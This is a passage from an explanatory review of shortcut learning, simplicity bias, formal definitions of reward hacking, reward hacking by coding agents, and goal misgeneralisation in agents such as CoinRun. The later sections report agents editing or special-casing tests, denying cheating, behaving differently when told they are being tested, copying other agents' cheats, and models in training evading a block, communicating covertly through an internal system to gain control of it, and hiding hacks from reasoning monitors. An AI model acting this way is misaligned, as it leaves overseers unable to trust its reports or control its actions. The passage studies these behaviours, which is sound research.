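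The example also makes the core feature unrealistically easy to use. In real pictures the core feature varies from one example to the next. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that classifying every picture by its core features then takes larger weights than using them only for the few exceptions and leaving the rest to the shortcut. The maximum-margin solution keeps the weights small, so it can include the shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a linear task where the core feature fully determines the label but maximising the margin makes the classifier depend more on the shortcut. They reduced shortcut learning on image and language tasks by changing the loss to favour equal margins for all examples.

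### Simplicity bias

A feature can be easy to use because it is large or because a simple rule connects it to the label. Training tends to find simple rules, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*. Many considered it a strength, since a simple rule is less likely to fit coincidences in the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make a network ignore features that predict the label better.

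"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one cut. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so it needs four. When both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the linear one, even when there were 249 complex features and a single simple one. Scrambling all the complex features didn't change the networks' answers, while scrambling the simple one reduced them to guessing.

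The researchers then joined pictures in pairs, always placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of the four reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95 percent of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks still used the simple feature. They scored 98 percent or more on the training examples, presumably because they memorised many of the cases that the simple feature got wrong, but only about 95 percent on new examples. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100 percent. So the preference for simplicity can lower even an i.i.d. score, which shortcuts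 normally don't lower.

Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to bring out the effect, and they only conjecture that it is as extreme elsewhere. Some evidence for the effect comes from more natural images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks tend to learn from a few coarse patterns of light and dark on images where texture matters most, although the many fine-grained patterns predict the label better.

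Part of the explanation is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Under the logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 50 percent has 50 times the effect of one at 99 percent. Once a network can use one feature to classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples have little effect on the weights, so the network learns other features slowly or not at all.

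*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs did, because it kept the network from becoming so confident from one feature alone.

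*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that something similar happens in a small nonlinear network under ordinary training. The correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input alone predicts the label. A third input usually equals the label. The network learns this shortcut first, exponentially fast, and its confidence then suppresses learning of the correct rule. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

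Their proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. They also have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule, as the linear classifier did. It still retains the shortcut, with separate groups of units for the two rules.

### Features that a network encodes but hardly uses

A network that follows a shortcut may therefore have learned the core feature too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training pictures. They reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A standard network scored 73.8 percent. When they replaced the background with plain grey,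 the same network scored 93.7 percent, so it could recognise the birds well enough without the background's influence.

Another network, trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4 percent, but this rose to 94 percent on grey backgrounds. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so much of their ability to recognize birds may have come from that earlier training.

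The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier on the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small set of pictures in which every combination was equally common. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so any improvement had to come from features the network already computed.

| Accuracy in percent | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
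|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by how common it was in training, so they fall when a network stops using a shortcut that usually worked.

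This changes how we should interpret Shah and colleagues' experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on similar glued pictures. When the digit on top always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every conflicting picture wrong. Yet a new linear classifier could still recover the lower picture with high accuracy when that picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less successful with cars and trucks, unless the training data had included some conflicting pictures, and 1 percent was enough.

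But a successful new classifier shows only that the information was there, not that the original network used it much. Retraining the last layer is also a limited remedy. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it raised the shape bias on the disputed cue-conflict test from 21.4 to 34 percent, much less than training entirely on repainted pictures did. It also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and collect examples that break it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing groups, but the retrained networks remained susceptible to shortcuts.

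### More data and more varied data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, where each possible rule has a total cost of

bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example due to its errors

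A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe but makes more errors. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example by making fewer errors. The intended rule then gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 10,000 examples. If the shortcut makes no errors in the training data, its total description stays shorter however many examples there are.

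They tested this by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In a second experiment, they added small watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many different patterns. With enough data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks, so more data can lead a network away from the intended rule as well as towards it. Across all variations, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

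The variety of the data matters too. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each sequence a "trigger" word appeared twice, and the network had to repeat the word that followed it the first time. The general solution, called an *induction head*, is to look back for the earlier trigger and copy the next word. But within each training sequence, the same amount of filler came before each trigger, so the answer was always in the middle. A network could learn, for instance, that a trigger in position 9 means the answer is in position 5.

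This shortcut is a separate association for every length of sequence, whereas the copying rule is the same for all of them. Varying the lengths therefore weakens each association and leaves the copying rule at full strength. Kawata and colleagues measure the relative strength of the shortcut with the ratio

R = (largest value of *q*/ℓ) ÷ (sum of all values of *q*/ℓ)

where ℓ is the amount of filler and *q* is how often that amount occurs. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If it varies evenly from 3 to 8, R falls to about 0.27. They proved that their simplified network learns the copying rule when R is low enough and the shortcut when it is too high, with a stricter threshold the more trigger words there are. A three-layer transformer under ordinary training showed a similar but less abrupt change.

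A robot dataset can be very large and still lack the right kind of variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that different groups gathered separately. They asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

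In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a policy on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another. When they gave it the second task's instruction from the first viewpoint, it performed the first task. The viewpoint alone had identified the task throughout training, so the policy could succeed without using the words.

Xing and colleagues show mathematically that this correlation weakens when each part of the collection contains more variety and when the parts overlap, for example by showing the same objects from several viewpoints. Altering existing recordings to add variety and overlap also reduced the shortcuts. But variety doesn't help against a rule that succeeds in every training situation. In reinforcement learning, aiming for the reward itself could be such a rule.

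Even after training, the amount of reasoning a model does can change which cues it relies on. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a task in which language models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73, but as some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Giving them a few students' actual grades as examples shifted the weight back towards hours of study.

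## Reward hacking: its definition and its record in language models

Shortcuts show up when conditions change, but reward hacking may not, because the score itself is flawed. The boat in the lagoon looks like a failure only when we compare its score with what the designers wanted.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this comparison into a formal definition. They start with two reward functions, the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and the proxy. Each gives every policy a *return*, the total reward the policy can expect to collect. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

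proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, and true return of π > true return of π′

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values all the rooms equally, so the true return is the number of clean rooms. The table compares two incomplete proxies. One rewards only a clean attic, and the other rewards a clean attic and a clean bedroom.

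| Rooms the robot cleans | True return | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. No switch has this effect under the attic-and-bedroom proxy, which omits some differences, such as whether the kitchen is clean, but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

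A proxy can also go wrong if it leaves out how much each room matters. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

The attic-and-bedroom proxy is safe only because every policy in the table does the same thing each time. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected return is 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true return of 1 but a proxy return of 0, so the coin-tossing policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true return is lower.

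Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies includes all the small random variations around some policy, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards. If the policy can vary slightly in every direction and the two sets of weights disagree, some variation raises one sum and lowers the other.

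Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, because that set also contains small random variations. But with a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Its practical implications are also limited, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training is very unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for doing so. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan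 and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that leaves out more of the harmless cases. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), they argue that a definition should cover only proxies that someone might reasonably choose, and should say how bad the result must be to count as hacking. They therefore compare the optimised policy with a *reference policy*, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, such a proxy is hackable if

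true return of the best policy by the proxy < true return of the reference policy

Suppose the reference robot tosses a separate coin for each room, so that it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The attic-only proxy then has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true reward, which might look good enough to use. But a robot optimised for it may clean the attic and stop. Its true return would be 1, which is less than the reference robot's 1.5, so this counts as hacking. A robot optimised for the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two rooms. The coin-tossing policy that made this proxy hackable under the stricter definition no longer matters, because optimising the proxy would never produce that policy.

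### From robots to language models

Researchers can't apply either definition directly to a language model that fixes software, because nobody can write down the true reward for good software. For language models, they use "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean passing a check without doing the task that the check was meant to measure. They also often study finished models, which receive no reward during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, discusses both how a model in training can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward and how a finished model might exploit loopholes in tests.

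*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, a habit that came from training. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on this reward learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used these models' answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. A model could learn this habit without recognizing that it was exploiting anything.

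Agents that write and run code have more ways to interfere with their own tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were doing this. In one case, models such as OpenAI's o3 interfered with how a test measured time so that they scored better.

METR also tried asking the models not to hack, but none of the instructions came close to stopping them. In the results Rogero reprints, the models hacked in 80 percent of attempts with the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 percent, as did a longer request saying that researchers would use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked the models to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. All these figures are multiples of 5, which would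 fit 20 attempts per wording. If so, 80 and 95 percent differ by only three attempts, which is too few to conclude that the last request increased hacking.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat by giving them coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so that no one had to judge each solution. They adapted tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software projects with many files. They used a language model to change the unit tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, a test might expect 5 where the task requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

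The researchers told the agents to prioritize the written task and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. To check that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, they ran each altered test on the project's original fix and on a version with no changes, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

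GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mostly by editing the tests, which they had been told not to do. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

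The 76 percent rate estimates how often GPT-5 ends up cheating on tasks that can't be passed honestly, so it doesn't mean that the model cheats on three quarters of ordinary tasks. The rate could be too low, since an agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest.

Unlike METR, Zhong and colleagues found that instructions could greatly reduce cheating. They tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest told the models to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the task, which lowered the rates to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

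The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so calling every pass a cheat is a little harsh. The strictest instructions removed the ambiguity and gave the agent something else to do, whereas most of METR's requests only told it what to avoid. This may explain part of the difference, but the type of task matters too. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54 percent of the time under similarly strict instructions, compared with 66 percent under looser ones.

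### Catching a hack when honest work could pass

Most tasks have an honest solution, so a pass alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where cheating was easy, for example by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. It compared three ways of detecting cheating: extra unit tests that the agent never saw, a language model acting as judge, and an automatic check for changes to the test files. It also checked the results against human review.

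The hidden tests work like a small out-of-distribution test. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail on new inputs. But a genuine attempt at a solution may also fail if it has a bug, so a failure needs further investigation. Gabor and colleagues found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little.

Language models seem to be worse at detecting cheating on larger projects. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models used as judges detected 86 to 89 percent of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. If a judge misses half the cheating on complicated work, a low measured rate of cheating there is weak evidence of honesty.

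Two other benchmarks avoid this problem by recording particular actions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in realistic coding tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses one. Yonas Atinafu and Robin Cohen (2026), at the University of Waterloo, built a benchmark in which agents train machine-learning models while a log records which files the agents open or change. The log can reveal whether an agent tampered with the evaluation or looked at test data during training. Such records are less open to dispute than a judge's opinion, but they cover only the kinds of hacking that the designers thought of.

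*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with loopholes like those in ordinary work. For instance, an agent could skip a verification step or infer the answer from information stored alongside the task. Hacking rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek-R1 model. These are far below the rates on impossible tasks, as we would expect if agents cheat more when they are stuck. Rogero notes that some models that didn't hack the standard tasks did hack harder versions.

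Sometimes the solution is correct, and the only problem is where it came from. In June 2026, Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a harder successor of SWE-bench. According to Rogero, the examining model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had found an existing solution instead of working one out. No hidden test would catch this, because the solutions were right. Looking up an existing fix is often sensible in an actual job, but it counts as a hack here because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether Claude could work out the fix itself.

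Anthropic found a more elaborate version of this in a test of web research, where Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark and searched for its answers. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

The research group Transluce also searched records of real programming sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2 percent of the sessions. This suggests that reward hacking isn't limited to artificial puzzles, although false claims of success and weakened checks are not quite the same as cheating to pass a test.

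### Do agents recognise their own shortcuts?

An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has noticed a shortcut. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the hacking episodes, which often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. The agents could usually describe what they were doing, but we can't infer from this how often they considered it cheating. Some clearly did, because Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training that ends with "Let's hack" after describing a way around a test.

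The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A model's denial alone can't show whether it was trying to hide the cheating or was mistaken about what it had done or what the rules allowed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat. The line told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. With it, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. The line did not mention shortcuts, so it should have made little difference if Fable 5.2 had simply failed to recognise the shortcut as something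 to avoid.

The experiment took a couple of days, its main comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They also report that in other runs, the automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. This looked like a fault in the graders at first because the model's description of its work seemed fine, but the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered.

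If other models respond to such cues in the same way, their rates on a benchmark could be low because they can tell they are being tested. Those rates would then be hard to apply to everyday use.

### Do more capable models hack more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks, and GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, had some of the highest rates. But the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero says that Cursor also found more hacking among more capable models, except in the GPT family. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of agents on long coding projects, found that more capable models hacked less overall.

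Part of the conflict may come from the tasks. Suppose agents cheat only after failing to solve a task honestly. Then

share of attempts with a hack = share not solved honestly × share of those in which the agent hacks

A benchmark can show a stronger model hacking either more or less often than a weaker one, depending on whether its tasks can be solved honestly. Suppose the weaker model solves half of its ordinary tasks honestly and hacks 20 percent of the rest, while the stronger model solves 90 percent honestly and hacks 60 percent of the rest. The weaker model then hacks 10 percent of all ordinary tasks, and the stronger model hacks 6 percent. On impossible tasks, which neither model can solve honestly, the weaker model hacks 20 percent and the stronger model 60 percent.

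This calculation is too simple for real agents, some of which may look for a known answer before trying anything else. But it suggests that researchers should report both how often a model hacks and how many tasks it can solve without hacking.

Developers also work to reduce hacking in newer models, so comparing old and new models mixes the effects of capability and of that work. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, though METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. Yet OpenAI's later models have some of the lowest hacking rates on a different test.

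In December 2026, the press used that test to report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of results from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and found cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

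Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the ranking.

| Model | Cheating rate, percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

In both the Claude Opus and Gemini families, the newer models cheated much less. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top may not mean much. Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times, and a rate of 0.8 percent is about one run in 125. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

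Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a test as reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a bad way to meet a target, but it is quite different from rigging a score. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

On a different benchmark, still in development, peralice reports higher average rates for the same models, about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Both sets of results support the view that recent models can have low rates, but we can't expect either set of figures to hold on other tasks.

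### Closing the loopholes

When Zhong and colleagues hid the unit tests from the agents, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. But the agents did worse on the ordinary tasks, because they had been using the tests to find real mistakes. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored this benefit. It also reduced cheating, especially by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing the tests, but it didn't stop other methods of cheating.

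Agents cheated more when they received feedback and could try again. On average across models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. An agent whose honest attempt has just failed has more reason to look for another way to pass. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents the option to stop and ask for human help. This lowered the cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but lowered it much less for Opus 4.1.

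In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark designers should treat reward hacking as a security problem from the start. They studied past cases, identified eight recurring flaws, and turned them into a checklist for designers.

Loopholes matter more in training, because a hack that earns reward becomes more likely in future. The Qwen team at Alibaba encountered such a loophole when training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model for programming agents. Many training tasks for these agents come from public software projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the real fix online. The team blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

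The Qwen team plotted scores on a version of SWE-bench over the course of training, with and without a hacking blocker. Rogero takes the comparison as some evidence that training reinforces hacks when nothing blocks them. A blocker also makes the score easier to interpret, because without one a rising score could mean that the model is getting better at fixing software or at finding fixes that someone else wrote.

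Later work by the Qwen team found that penalising specific patterns of hacking detected during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A fix can also be temporary. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. According to Rogero, OpenAI noticed in early July, when the system crashed. The company removed the models' access, fixed the faults they had used and resumed training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

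Not every model learns to hack so readily. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking develops. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily. The same loophole may therefore cause more hacking in some models than in others.

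Agents can also pick up a hack from each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. They had learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, which may have made cheating look permitted. But among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

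Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Fixing or rejecting one exploit therefore may not be enough if other agents can still read about it.

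Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking, since many models describe their exploits there. This is useful as long as developers don't make the monitor's output part of the training signal. If they do, the model can earn more reward by hiding the hack from the monitor than by giving it up. Rogero cites experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which models trained this way learned to disguise their reasoning while continuing to hack.

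## What a rewarded system has learned to aim at

Suppose a coding agent writes working programs throughout its training and earns full reward for them. It may be aiming at working programs, at something that always accompanied them, such as passing the visible tests, or at the reward itself. In the last case, it writes working programs only because the *grader*, the automatic process that scores its output, rewards them. These aims earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same programs, so a high reward can't show which one the agent has.

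*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to a particular result. Saying that a system has an aim in this sense is a way to predict what it does, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a desire. Researchers can find out what a system aims at by changing its situation so that the possible aims require different actions.

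### CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrong aim

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, so this reward, unlike the score in the boat race, is exactly what the designers wanted. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

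The CoinRun agent's failure is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its abilities in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the lava or got stuck would instead have failed by losing its abilities. Unlike a reward hacker, the CoinRun agent also scores badly on its own reward once the coin is moved.

To make the definition precise, Langosco and colleagues ask which of two descriptions better explains the agent's path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

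probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward > probability of the path if it is following a fixed routine

They tried this in a small grid maze. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. For one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

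The agent's success rate alone would have been misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a trained agent still got the coin in 59 percent of levels. A program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin was often in its way. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

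They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere. In the two-feature calculation, a small share of exceptions also eventually made the classifier stop using the shortcut.

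Exceptions during training didn't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, the agent still used location as a guide. It got better at finding the cheese as the region grew, but location stopped mattering only when the region was quite large.

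Going right and going to the wall also coincide in CoinRun's training levels, so researchers ran another test to tell which the agent was aiming at. They made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, the system's *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Training had therefore given the policy and the critic different targets, both of them wrong.

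Whether a system has learned the wrong aim sometimes depends on what its designers wanted, as with the stars and moons. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which is a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects.

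Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. Keys are easier to get than opened chests, which may be why the agent learned to aim at keys.

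### Why reward need not become the aim

The CoinRun agent seems to have been aiming at neither coins nor reward. It could in principle have had reward as its goal and wrongly predicted that reaching the right-hand wall would produce it, but a network whose only input is the screen doesn't need any representation of reward to run to the right.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the general argument in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. It starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest methods, an action changes the weights by

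step size × (reward − usual reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward here only determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did, and the network may never receive it as an input. Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does so. The network is processing rubbish and bins while the robot works, so each press strengthens whatever led from seeing rubbish to putting it away. The robot might later learn how the button works and find that it could press the button itself. But training has strengthened a tendency to bin rubbish, not to press buttons, so the robot would have no obvious reason to press it.

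This argument shows that a system need not learn to aim at reward, but doesn't rule it out. If the robot had happened to press the button during training, that would have been reinforced too. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, accepts Turner's point and gives an extreme example. A model that memorises a good action for every training situation earns full reward without representing reward at all. The post adds that reasoning about reward has nevertheless appeared in real training runs.

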